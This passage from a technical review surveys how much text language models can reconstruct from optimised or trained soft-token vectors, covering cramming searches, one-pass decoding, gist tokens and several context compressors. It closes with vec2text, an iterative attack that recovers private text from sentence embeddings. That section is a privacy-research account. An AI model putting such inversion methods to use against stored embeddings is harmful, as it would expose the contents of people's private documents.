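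Outside the Llama family, utilisation varied more. Among models of about a billion parameters, the newer ones did better than the older Pythia and OPT. Within Pythia, utilisation in tokens fell from 9% for the 160M model to under 6% for the 2.8B model, whereas in Mamba it rose with size, from about 8% to 17%. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that low utilisation might mean a model was not trained enough for its size.

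### Several vectors for one text

The same search works with several vectors m₁, …, m_K in front of the passage. If each vector can contribute the same number of bits, the length of text should grow in proportion to K. With Pythia-160M, Kuratov and colleagues reached 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors. They could not go further because the tokens and vectors together filled the model's 2,048-position context window.

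Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the number per vector falls because either the search becomes less efficient with more vectors or the model has trouble using so many.

Meyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with one to five vectors and a stricter test, in which the model had to generate the whole passage correctly by itself. For each number of vectors, they looked for the length at which the model reproduced half of the passages. Success was nearly certain well below that length and dropped sharply around it. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the length rose almost exactly linearly with the number of vectors, both for books and for random tokens. For Pythia-1B, they report an increase of about 137 tokens per added vector.

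A frozen model can also generate text in a single pass, instead of one token at a time. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets obtained hundreds of correct tokens this way from two learned vectors.

Kuratov and colleagues also estimate that all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, would fit into 128 vectors with Llama-3.1-8B or 256 with Llama-3.2-1B. This is a long extrapolation. For the 1B model, they extrapolate from 16 vectors to 256 and assume about 469 tokens per vector, more than the 448 they measured with 16 vectors. If the number of tokens per vector kept falling as vectors were added, the book would need more than 256. For the 8B model, they report no experiments with more than one vector.

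### How much depends on the search

Kuratov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for every model. Tarasov and colleagues tried four rates, and with Pythia-1.4B, higher rates let them pack more tokens into a vector. At 0.01, they packed an average of 188 tokens, close to the 160 that Kuratov and colleagues had found. The average rose to 274 tokens at 0.1, 544 at 0.5 and 558 at 1.0, all with perfect reconstruction.

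This weakens the case for treating utilisation as a sign of how well a model has trained. In the original comparison, Pythia-1.4B encoded less than a third as much text as Llama-3.2-1B, but with a better learning rate it encoded more than the Llama model's 512 tokens. At least part of the gap between older and newer models therefore came from optimiser settings. Llama-3.1-8B was less sensitive to the learning rate, averaging between 934 and 1,298 tokens across the four rates with no steady trend.

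Changing the form of the search made a large difference too. Instead of adjusting the numbers in m directly, Tarasov and colleagues wrote the vector as

m = Wz + b

where z is a much shorter vector, of 256 numbers in most of their runs, and W and b convert it to full size. The optimiser adjusts W, z and b together, separately for each passage. The average for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1,438 tokens to 1,697, and for SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 to 957.

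The direct search could have reached any vector the formula can produce, since m is still an ordinary list of numbers. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the direct search therefore missed vectors that encode nearly three times as much text as the ones it found. The model's information gain rose from 1,208 bits to 3,271, or about 1.6 bits for each of the vector's 2,048 numbers. The yield of roughly one bit per number in the Llama models thus depends on the searches used, and better searches may well exceed it.

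## How does a model unpack such a vector, and does it hold meaning?

Kuratov and colleagues scored their vectors by teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each step. Someone who has only the vector can't supply those tokens, so Tarasov and colleagues had the models write out the passages by themselves. Llama-3.1-8B got 0.4% of the tokens right with vectors that had scored 99.1% under teacher forcing.

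### Why 99% can mean failure

Most of the errors stem from the first two tokens. In all 50 passages, the 8B model ranked a wrong token first in both positions, even under teacher forcing. If a vector encoded "The harbour froze in March" in this way, the model would get "froze", "in" and "March" right when given "The harbour". Without those two words, it might begin with "A ship" and never return to the original sentence.

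The opening tokens are probably the last to be predicted correctly because they have little or no earlier text to narrow the choice, so the vector has to supply nearly all the information. When Tarasov and colleagues tripled the weight of the first two tokens in the loss, Llama-3.2-1B got the first one right in every passage but still got the second one wrong in every passage.

The paper gives three free-running scores for the older method with the same model and the same length of 1,568 tokens:

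| Passages | Accuracy under teacher forcing | Wrong tokens per passage | Accuracy in free-running decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.07% | about 15 | 0.4% |
| probably 10 | 99.72% | about 4 | 1.3% |
| probably 50 | 99.96% | fewer than 1 | 40% |

The number of passages is uncertain in two rows. The paper compares the 1.3% with a new-method result that matches its 10-passage experiment, and the 40% with one that matches its main 50-passage experiment. Tarasov and colleagues don't explain why the scores differ, but the searches clearly got closer to a perfect result in some runs than in others. The 40% has a standard deviation of 49 points, as one would expect if about four in ten passages were reproduced exactly and the rest failed almost at once. The older method can therefore produce exact copies of 1,568 tokens, though not reliably.

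### Adding one token at a time

Tarasov and colleagues propose progressive cramming, which replaces the single search with a series of short ones. They optimise the vector until the model predicts the first token correctly, then add the second token to the target and continue from the current vector. They repeat this until a new token takes more than 1,000 steps or the whole passage has taken 10,000. This method gave the average of 1,438 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, all correct under teacher forcing.

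For this model, where a search ends depends heavily on the step budget. In a repeat of the experiment, the searches used an average of 9,981 of the 10,000 steps. With the loss at T = 0.25, giving Pythia-1.4B five times as many steps raised its average from 670 tokens to 768.

More surprising tokens tend to take more steps. Tarasov and colleagues measured surprise as the token's cross-entropy under the model without the vector, and found rank correlations with the number of steps between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models. The correlation was positive in every passage, and the token's position did not explain it. In the example sentence, "harbour" at 12 bits should take many steps and "in" at 2 bits only a few. This fits the earlier finding that the limit is closer to a number of bits than to a number of tokens.

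In exact arithmetic, a model that predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing will also reproduce the text perfectly in free-running decoding, so the main results list 100% for the latter. In practice, an appendix reports, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced only 68.5% of the tokens and Pythia-1.4B only 70.5%.

Rounding causes the lost tokens. The search stops as soon as each correct token scores higher than every other token, even if only slightly. The attention software adds up its terms in an order that depends on the length of the text, so the scores differ very slightly between processing a whole passage at once and generating it token by token. When two scores are nearly tied, this difference can put the wrong token first, and an error near the start ruins the text that follows. When Tarasov and colleagues kept the length of the computation constant during decoding, they recovered most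 of the lost tokens.

They also tried requiring each correct token to have a clear lead in the model's raw scores. A lead of 2 brought free-running accuracy to 97%, with an average of 1,251 tokens. With a lead of 1 and extra weight on the tokens that fell short of it, accuracy reached 100%, but the average fell to 700 tokens, or 843 with the low-dimensional form of the search. Requiring an exact copy under ordinary decoding therefore seems to reduce capacity well below 1,438 tokens.

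### Many vectors for one text

Each added token moves the vector a little, so the successive vectors trace a path through a space of 4,096 dimensions. Tarasov and colleagues analysed these paths with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For Llama-3.1-8B, 83 directions account for 99% of the variation.

A vector rebuilt from 83 directions doesn't reproduce the text well, which suggests that the text occupies more than 83 dimensions. Near-perfect accuracy takes substantially more directions. Paths are also often low-dimensional simply because each point starts from the last. A random walk with the same step sizes needs about 41 directions for SmolLM2-1.7B, whose real paths need 33. For the 8B model, the random walk needs 51, fewer than the real path.

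The vectors that reproduce a given text are spread much more widely than any one path. Tarasov and colleagues started several searches from the same vector with different learning rates and compared the results whenever at least two reproduced the same text perfectly. With the 8B model, the information gains differed by about 1%, yet the vectors were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from their common starting point. Their directions from that point had an average cosine of 0.18, an angle of about 80 degrees. In Gemma 3-4B, the angle was about 88 degrees. Because the searches shared a starting point, these solutions are not fully independent, and Tarasov and colleagues expect fresh random starts to make them differ even more.

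Many vectors can encode a long text, but they still aren't easy to find. Tarasov and colleagues took a plane through each path and measured the area where vectors still gave more than 90% accuracy. This area shrank roughly a hundredfold between the start of a passage and the longest version that fitted.

They also looked for a subspace that would work for every text. For SmolLM2-1.7B, they repeated the low-dimensional search, m = Wz + b, with one W and one b shared across 50 passages, so that only the 256 numbers in z varied between passages. The average was 742 tokens, compared with 957 when each passage had its own W and b. But when they froze W and b and optimised z for 50 new passages, the average fell to 8.7 tokens and the information gain to 36 bits.

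Some of this loss is expected with so few free numbers. SmolLM2-1.7B gains up to 1.6 bits per number in a full vector, so 256 numbers might gain about 400 bits, but the result was less than a tenth of that. W has over 500,000 numbers, or about 10,000 per original passage, so much of what looked like a common subspace was probably information about those particular texts. The collapse is also evidence against one explanation in the paper, that solutions are so dense that even a random subspace would contain some.

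### Which layers extract the text

To find out where the model uses the vector, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to it at selected layers and left the rest of the computation unchanged, a method called attention knockout. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking it at one of the earliest layers sharply reduced the share of tokens the model got right. Attention to the vector was highest in the later layers, but blocking it at any one of them made little difference. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B behaved the same way. Information from the vector therefore seems to reach later positions in the early layers, and the remaining layers can work with what is already in those positions' own hidden states.

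The later layers contribute to capacity. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, trained them briefly to repair the damage, and repeated the token-by-token search. The table shows the average number of tokens.

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | – |
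| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | – | 1,438 |

Even one layer of Llama-3.1-8B can extract 97 tokens, and all 32 layers extract about 15 times as many. Wider models also extract more. With eight layers each, SmolLM2 models extracted 42 tokens at a width of 576, 85 at 960 and 429 at 2,048.

The paper's figures include exceptions to its claim that capacity rises steadily with depth and model size. SmolLM2-1.7B did worse with all 24 layers than with four, and it beat the larger SmolLM3-3B at every depth. The drop at full depth is probably due to the search method, since the low-dimensional search did far better with the same full model.

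A vector can encode text even when the transformer layers are untrained. When Tarasov and colleagues gave SmolLM2-1.7B random transformer layers but kept its trained embeddings and output layer, a vector could still encode 148 tokens. When they instead randomized only the output layer, a vector encoded just 34. Random layers contain no learned information about language, so a vector can encode a fair amount of text as an arbitrary code unrelated to its meaning.

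A frozen model can also reproduce much longer texts if it receives trained vectors at every layer instead of a single one at the input. With this method, called prefix tuning, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 4,096 tokens perfectly under teacher forcing. That is about ten times as many as from one input vector, but it took 16 times as many trained numbers. The 8B model reproduced 8,192 tokens, and the test at the next length ran out of memory.

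### Does the vector hold meaning?

HellaSwag is a test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a short text. For each question, Tarasov and colleagues optimised a vector to reproduce the opening text, then put the vector in front of that same text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 43.3%.

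These results show that the vector disrupts the model, but they reveal little about what the vector contains, because the model could still read the original text. Knockout again links the disruption to the early layers. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers returned HellaSwag accuracy to normal but made reconstruction fail.

On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the model had to write an answer. When a vector encoded only the five worked examples and the question stayed as ordinary text, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 48.1%. With a random vector instead, accuracy was 62.7%, so the drop comes from the optimisation, not merely from an unfamiliar input. When the vector encoded both the examples and the question, accuracy was 0% and none of the output was a valid answer.

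The vector's training could explain the score of zero, so the result isn't decisive. The search optimised the vector to make the model recite the prompt from its first token, so the model may have recited the prompt instead of answering it. The random vector isn't a control for this condition, because the model scored 62.7% with it and so must have been able to read the question.

In a small experiment, SmolLM2-1.7B had to continue a text after reciting it from a vector. The model received a vector encoding 32 tokens and generated 64, so the second half was its own continuation. A judge model rated the opening as adequately restored in 15 of 16 cases, and the continuation as relevant in 10 and coherent in 8. While writing the continuation, the model had the recited words in its context and could use them like any other text.

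Tarasov and colleagues conclude that such vectors can work by "brittle steering" and need not encode information the model can use flexibly. In their lay summary, they make the stronger claim that the vector "preserves no usable meaning" and mostly hijacks the model's attention. Their experiments contradict the attention claim, since the layers that attend most to the vector matter least. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector also received less attention on average (38%) than the usual start-of-text marker does in ordinary text (71%).

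Steering is a fair description of what the vector does, but the vector can still encode the text. The average information gain of 4,391 bits is enough to single out one passage among about 10^1,322 equally likely ones. A vector that steers the model to exactly that passage encodes it in the sense D(v) = t, however fragile the result. A zip file contains a novel in the same sense, although nobody can answer questions about the plot from the compressed bytes. The tests support a narrower claim, that there is no sign the model can make good use of the text before writing it out.

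### A whole passage in one pass

Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, the preprint of their work on one-pass decoding, took the passage's tokens out of the input altogether. They optimise two vectors, e and m, and give the frozen model the sequence

e, m, m, …, m

with as many positions as the passage has tokens. The model has to predict the first token at the first position, the second token at the second, and so on, all in one pass. It never sees a correct earlier token or one of its own. An error at one position therefore can't spoil the next, and 99% accuracy really does mean that 99% of the output is right.

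The table shows the maximum length at which each model reached 99%, alongside Kuratov and colleagues' figures for one vector with teacher forcing.

| Model | One pass, books | One pass, random words | Teacher forcing, books | Teacher forcing, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 362 | 256 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 362 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 724 | 512 | 1,568 | 792 |

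Llama-3.2-1B failed even on two-token texts when every input position held a copy of the same vector. Attention takes a weighted average of value vectors, and in Llama models position affects only the weights. If all the inputs are identical, every average is the same, so the model computes the same state at every position and has to predict the same token at each.

With e in front, an attention head in the first layer produces

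αᵢ v(e) + (1 − αᵢ) v(m)

at position i, where v(e) and v(m) are the two value vectors and αᵢ is the weight on e. The weight can change from position to position, partly because e competes with more and more copies of m. Later layers can turn these differences into different tokens. Mezentsev and Oseledets offer another possible reason for needing two vectors: one of them may serve as an attention sink, a position that absorbs attention the model has no other use for.

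A single passage-specific vector can be enough, with the other shared across many texts, but it is harder to find. Mezentsev and Oseledets shared either e or m among 256 passages of 256 tokens each and ran ten searches for each passage. Keeping the best search for each passage gave at least 99% of tokens correct on average, while the average over all ten was 83% to 86%.

These results show that a model can unpack a vector without generating text step by step. Generating step by step mainly helps it take advantage of predictable text, since earlier words make later ones much easier to guess in prose but help little in a random list. With the same number of vectors, the one-pass method typically encoded about half as much information as the step-by-step method for natural text, and nearly as much for random words. Passages that the models had written themselves should be especially predictable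 to them, but the one-pass method couldn't encode longer passages of this text than of books. The model must still use some knowledge of language in one pass, because random words remained harder than prose.

The solutions also seem better organised than those for step-by-step decoding. Vectors for the same text were almost always closer together than vectors for different texts. A straight line between two solutions passed through vectors that failed, but Mezentsev and Oseledets could join the two with a curved path of working vectors at most 1.2 times as long. This gives them hope that a network could learn to produce such vectors directly.

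Some evidence suggests that the vectors also hold content beyond the exact words. In one experiment, the models wrote ten continuations for each of 50 openings, and vectors were optimised for the continuations alone. Two continuations of the same opening had closer vectors than two equally similar continuations of different openings. The vectors may therefore reflect something about the kind of context in which a text would occur.

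### Looking for meaning in the two vectors

A follow-up by Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, examined e and m separately. For each text, they made nine paraphrases and six versions with typing errors, optimised vectors for all of them with Llama-3.2-1B, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The m vectors of related versions clustered more clearly than the e vectors. They infer that m carries more of the meaning and suggest that e may carry more of the syntax, but leave a quantitative test to future work. Paraphrases share words as well as meaning, so the clusters could partly reflect vocabulary.

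They then tried to add meaning to e. Pulling it strongly towards a separate model's embedding of the same text damaged reconstruction, while a weak pull left the two almost unrelated. Reconstruction stayed accurate when they required only that the similarities between the e vectors of different texts match the similarities between the texts' embeddings. This constraint is mild, since they applied it to six texts at a time, which gives 15 similarities to match. Still, the result shows that the many solutions leave room to choose vectors whose arrangement reflects meaning.

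Two other papers from 2026 change the search. *Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size* adds the optimised vector at an inner layer and addresses the gap between teacher forcing and free-running decoding. The search first runs for 40 steps with the correct earlier tokens as the preceding text, and then the model has to generate the text on its own. If it fails, the search continues for 20 steps with the model's own output as the preceding text.

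*GradMem* (2026) cuts the search to one or two steps by training the system for this task in advance, while keeping the model that reads the vector frozen. With one vector, Llama-3.2-1B got at least 95% of the tokens right on texts of 8 tokens after one step and 32 tokens after two. Llama-3.2-3B reached 99% at 32 tokens. These texts are a small fraction of the length that a search of thousands of steps can encode with the same models.

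## How much can a trained compressor put into one soft token?

A trained compressor reads a text once and produces a few soft tokens, without a new search for each text. These soft tokens are vectors, or cached keys and values, that replace ordinary tokens in a model's context. Most researchers built these systems to reduce the compute that long prompts need. They mainly tested whether a model could still do its task with the compressed text, and only some checked whether it could repeat the text word for word.

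### Gist tokens

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, inserted a new "gist token" between an instruction and its input, as in "Translate this to French", then the gist token, then "The cat". They also changed the attention mask, which determines where each position can attend, so that "The cat" and the answer can attend to the gist token but not to the instruction. The gist token can attend to the instruction, so the model must use it to pass on both the task, translation, and the language, French.

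Training is ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and answers with this mask, and it changes the model's own weights. Afterwards, the model processes a new instruction once and keeps only the keys and values at the gist position.

With LLaMA-7B, one gist token worked about as well as ten. ChatGPT compared the gist model's answers with those of a similarly trained model given the full instruction, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The gist model's win rate was 49.7% on new instructions and 45.8% on a harder, hand-written set. A model given no instruction had win rates of 25.4% and 22.2%.

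Mu and colleagues found that a gist token can lose the exact wording of its instruction, though they did not test whether it could reproduce the instruction. When the instruction was to pick from a list of categories that included "Arts & Culture", one gist model answered "Culture". The instructions were also short. The hand-written ones averaged 26 tokens, hence the headline compression ratio of 26. At 3 to 4 bits per token, that is only about 80 to 100 bits, and a model can often answer well without knowing the exact words.

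### One vector and a full key-value entry

A gist token takes up one position in the context, but the model stores far more than one vector for it. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads that use keys and values of 128 numbers. One position therefore has

2 × 32 × 32 × 128 = 262,144 numbers

in the key-value cache, while a single vector in this model has 32 × 128 = 4,096. The gist token is 64 times as large.

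The ratio of 26 is a real saving in memory, because each ordinary token in the cache also takes up 262,144 numbers. But it overstates how much text fits into a vector, because 262,144 numbers would fill 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which works out to 0.4 tokens per vector.

All these numbers are computed from the 32 states that enter the layers. The first is the gist token's embedding, which is the same for every instruction, so only the other 31 states, or 126,976 numbers, can reflect the text. Many newer models store less because several attention heads share the same keys and values. Llama-3-8B has 8 sets of keys and values per layer instead of 32, so one position takes 65,536 numbers, 16 times as many as a single hidden-state vector.

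### Summary vectors passed between segments

Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023) developed AutoCompressors in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*. They split a long document into segments of up to 2,048 tokens and add 50 special tokens to the end of each. The model's output states at those 50 positions are the summary vectors, which the model receives as input before every later segment. AutoCompressors keep the summary vectors from all previous segments, whereas an earlier design, the recurrent memory transformer, passed on only those from the latest segment.

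The training loss is the usual cross-entropy on each segment, given the summaries of the earlier ones:

loss = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p(xₜ of segment i | earlier tokens of segment i, summaries of segments 1 to i−1)

This loss rewards summaries only for helping the model predict what comes next, not for letting it reproduce an earlier segment.

The results for Llama-2-7B are in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average cross-entropy in bits per token, so lower is better. On a 2,048-token segment, perplexity was 5.40 with no earlier text and 5.11 with the preceding 2,048 tokens compressed into 50 vectors. A comparison model that read the preceding tokens as plain text reached 4.88. Over the whole segment, the 50 vectors saved about 163 bits and the plain text saved about 299, so compression kept a little over half of the benefit.

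That is only about 3 bits per vector, though the vectors may hold more information than the model uses to predict the next segment. Longer contexts added little. With 150 vectors made from 6,144 tokens, perplexity fell to 5.07, about the same as with the last 512 tokens in plain text (5.06).

### The in-context autoencoder

*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a compressor trained to reproduce its input text. The encoder is a language model with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. The adapters and other new parts add about 1% to the number of parameters. The encoder reads a text followed by k memory tokens, and its output states at those k positions are the memory slots. The decoder is the original frozen model, which receives the slots as input vectors.

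Training combines two losses. One is for reconstructing c from the slots m₁, …, mₖ, and the other is for predicting the text o that followed c in the original document:

loss = −λ log p(c | m₁, …, mₖ) − (1 − λ) log p(o | m₁, …, mₖ)

Values of λ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. The gradient passes back through the frozen decoder to the encoder, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that this particular decoder can use.

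With LLaMA-7B and 128 slots, the decoder reproduced texts of up to about 300 tokens almost perfectly, or about 2.3 tokens per slot. At around 500 tokens, the median BLEU score was still above 98 out of 100, but the first error typically came a little under 60% of the way through the text. Many errors were paraphrases, such as "The experimental evidence proves" instead of "The results prove". With 64 or 32 slots, quality fell sharply.

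Ge and colleagues further trained their model on questions about texts, then had GPT-4 compare its answers from the slots with answers from the full text. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the answers from the slots were at least as good in 54.6% of cases with 128 slots and 77.8% with 256. Before this further training, a model of the same size could reproduce 512 tokens from 128 slots with a BLEU score of 99.5, so near-perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a model can use the slots as well as it uses the text.

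### Ordinary and random text

Ge and colleagues also tried to compress 512 tokens of unusual text into 128 slots. In one version, they replaced every token of a normal text with the next entry in the vocabulary. In another, the text was completely random.

| Text | Reconstruction loss | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Every token shifted by one entry | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Completely random | 4.55 | 0.2 |

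They see this as a sign that language models memorise much as people do. Optimised vectors seem at first to behave very differently, since Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce 792 tokens of random words from one of them.

Much of the contrast comes from differences between the tests. Kuratov and colleagues looked for the longest random text that would fit, whereas Ge and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens. If Ge and colleagues drew those tokens uniformly from LLaMA's 32,000-token vocabulary, each takes about 15 bits, compared with roughly 3.2 for normal text. The random text would then contain almost five times as many bits as normal text of the same length, and an optimised vector would also fail on a text that far over its limit.

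The slots seem to have encoded some information about the random text. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, it leaves about 6.6 of the 15 bits per token unexplained. The slots supplied the other 8.4, or about 34 bits per slot at four tokens each. The nearly perfect copies of normal text needed only about 13 bits per slot. Both figures are rough estimates, but they are far below the roughly 4,900 bits that an optimised vector of the same width can supply.

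The shifted text shows that predictability depends on the model. Anyone who knew the rule could undo the shift, so the text contains hardly any more information than the original. The system was not trained on such text and could not use the rule.

### 500xCompressor

In *500xCompressor*, Li, Su and Collier (2024) kept the adapted encoder and frozen decoder but gave the decoder each compressed token's keys and values at every layer, instead of a single vector per token. They trained the system on scientific abstracts and tested it on abstracts published after Llama-3-8B's training data ends, so the model could not have memorised them.

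The system compressed up to about 500 tokens into 16, 4 or 1 soft tokens. The table shows F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, averaged over five sets of questions. With the full text and suitable instructions, the model scored 61.4.

| Soft tokens | 500xCompressor (keys and values) | In-context autoencoder (vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45.3 | 44.5 |
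| 4 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 39.0 | 25.7 |

Passing on keys and values made a large difference only with a single soft token, and it did worse in a comparison at equal size. In Llama-3-8B, the keys and values for one position contain 65,536 numbers, as many as 16 vectors. The autoencoder scored 44.5 with 16 vectors, while 500xCompressor scored 39.0 with one token. The comparison doesn't include a model that sees only the question, so some of these answers may depend little on the compressed text.

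Exact reconstruction was much harder. Sastre and Rosá report that one 500xCompressor token gives a ROUGE score of about 0.6 for texts of around 200 tokens. ROUGE measures word overlap, and an exact copy scores 1. Sastre and Rosá's own optimised vectors reached that score with a model of the same size.

Soft tokens can hold information that the model gets wrong when it copies the text. When the model reconstructed a 96-token mathematics abstract from four soft tokens, it wrote "Kato modules" where the original had "Kato complexes". But when Li and colleagues asked which complexes had a certain property, its answer did say "complexes", though it was not quite right.

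The next table puts the four designs on a common scale, with an optimised vector for comparison.

| Method and model | Numbers per soft token | Text tokens per soft token | Text tokens per 4,096 numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gist token, LLaMA-7B | 262,144 | 26 | 0.4 | Answers nearly as good as with the full instruction |
| AutoCompressor, Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 41 | 41 | About half of the plain text's benefit for prediction |
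| In-context autoencoder, LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4 | 4 | Nearly exact copies |
| 500xCompressor, Llama-3-8B | 65,536 | up to 480 | 30 | Roughly 60% of the full-text F1 score, inexact copies |
| Optimised vector, Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 1,568 | Over 99% of tokens correct under teacher forcing |

### Where gist-style compression fails

Later work has achieved higher compression ratios on some tasks. *KV-Distill* (2025) criticises the in-context autoencoder for performing worse on tasks than the full text and for doing poorly at high ratios. According to Kuratov and colleagues, the *KV-Distill* method, which also compresses keys and values, can shrink the cache up to a hundredfold with negligible loss in question answering.

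Exact recall has improved much less. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares several gist-style designs, trained on the same data, across a wide range of tasks. The best design spread the gist tokens evenly through the text and kept their keys and values. The table gives its results with Llama-3.1-8B. The last column comes from a separate test in which a different model, Llama-3-8B, learned to recover the few tokens each gist token stood for.

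| Text tokens per gist token | Questions on long documents | Exact recall of inserted facts | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 41.6 | 93.9 | – |
| 4 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 77.3% |
| 8 | 40.2 | 26.9 | 39.9% |
| 32 | 37.6 | 11.9 | 10.0% |

Scores on long documents hardly changed, but exact recall fell sharply. Even at the lowest ratio, where the second model had 65,536 numbers to recover four tokens from, it got almost a quarter of the tokens wrong. The in-context autoencoder did better with one vector for every four tokens, probably because it was trained to reconstruct text. The gist models were trained only to predict text, and the second model had only 2,000 steps to learn to decode their output.

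Deng and colleagues also compared storing one vector per gist token with storing its keys and values, which take 16 times as many numbers. With one gist token for every four text tokens and all the gist tokens at the end of a segment, the average score on the long-context tasks was 29.3 with vectors and 30.9 with keys and values. Spreading the gist tokens through the text raised the average to 46.2, so their placement mattered far more than the extra numbers.

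They describe three typical failures. Predictions were worse at the start of each new segment, where the model had little context besides compressed text. Surprising facts were more likely to get lost. At eight text tokens per gist token, the model recalled an inserted word 50.7% of the time if the sentence was about the document's own subject, but 35.8% if it was about an unrelated "Mr. Tree". The model also tended to go wrong partway through long strings. When it had to repeat a 32-digit identifier, it got all 32 digits right less than half as often as it got the first four right.

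Gisting can fail even when there is no compression. In *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025), Petrov, Sandler and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B one gist token for each token of text, so the model only had to copy. On texts averaging 160 to 3,500 tokens, it still did noticeably worse than with the text itself, and on two of the five sets of longer texts it did little better than with no text. Averaging the stored activations of every few tokens worked better than gisting, with roughly half as many wrong answers on three datasets.

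One cause Petrov and colleagues identify is a delay. Normally, layer 5 at the question's positions can attend to what layer 4 computed for the text. With gist tokens, layer 5 first has to copy this information to the gist positions, so the question can't use it until layer 6. Correcting the delay helped only slightly. They found that the model also needed separate weights for compressing and answering, and gist tokens spread through the text, each attending only to a nearby stretch. GistPool, which makes all three changes, outperformed both gisting and averaging.

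### Why a single pass encodes so much less

In 2026, Tarasov and colleagues still put the limit for exact compression by a trained encoder at about ten tokens per vector, and none of the four designs above reproduced even that many exactly. Optimised vectors of the same size hold far more tokens, so vector size can't explain why trained encoders fall short.

One reason is that the encoder has to compress every text with the same weights. A search optimizes the vector for a single text and can correct it after every step, whereas the encoder writes its vectors once, without feedback from the decoder. In *GradMem*, one more step of feedback quadrupled the length of text that Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce.

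The encoders have also had limited training. The one-token version of 500xCompressor trained for 103,800 steps with a batch size of 4. If that was the total batch size, it trained on about 415,000 abstracts, less than a fifth of its training collection. In other designs, much of the training does little to improve compression. *UniGist* (2025) points out that when a model trains on a document in chunks, most tokens in natural text attend little to anything before their own chunk, so training does little to teach the model to compress earlier chunks well.

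Changing the training objective can help. When Deng and colleagues added a reconstruction loss, exact recall rose from 40.6 to 62.0 at four tokens per gist token, but only from 13.8 to 14.7 at 16 tokens per gist token.

A third difficulty is that very different vectors can encode the same text equally well, so the encoder has no single right answer to learn. An encoder trained to minimise the squared distance between its output and optimised vectors would tend towards their average, which may not reproduce the text at all.

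The in-context autoencoder and 500xCompressor avoid this problem by training through the decoder, which allows any vector that the decoder can use. But a trained compressor has to compute its vectors from the text by a rule that also works on new texts, and searching for a vector for a single passage doesn't favor vectors that such a rule could produce. It isn't known whether vectors produced by such a rule could encode a thousand tokens each. The shared subspace that Tarasov and colleagues fitted to one set of passages was almost useless for new ones.

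## How much text can be recovered from a sentence embedding?

Unlike natural hidden states, sentence embeddings come from encoders trained specifically to represent a whole text in one vector. Most help search engines find texts with similar meanings, so the training often does little to preserve the exact words. How much of the wording can be recovered matters for privacy because many companies store embeddings of private documents, assuming that nobody can turn them back into text.

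### Guess, re-embed, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is unsafe. They suppose that an attacker has an embedding e and can run the embedding model φ on any text, but can't see inside it. The attacker looks for the text x whose embedding points in the same direction as e, which means maximising the cosine

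cos(φ(x), e)

The cosine is 1 when the directions match exactly. There are far too many texts to try them all, so their method, vec2text, approaches the answer in steps:

1. A first network, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, writes a guess from e alone.
2. The attacker runs the embedding model on the guess, which gives a second vector, ê.
3. A second network, the corrector, takes e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
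4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, for up to 50 rounds.

One of their examples is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, had the right name and country but the wrong birth date and town. The second had the right year and profession. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

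Morris and colleagues tested 32-token passages from Wikipedia with GTR-base, an embedding model whose vectors have 768 numbers. Their attack recovered none of the passages exactly on its first guess and 40.6% after 50 rounds. The share rose to 92% when the attack kept several candidate texts in each round and continued from those whose embeddings were closest to the original's. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study of vec2text, describes earlier attacks that worked in a single step. Two of them found about half the words in the same passages but never recovered a whole passage.

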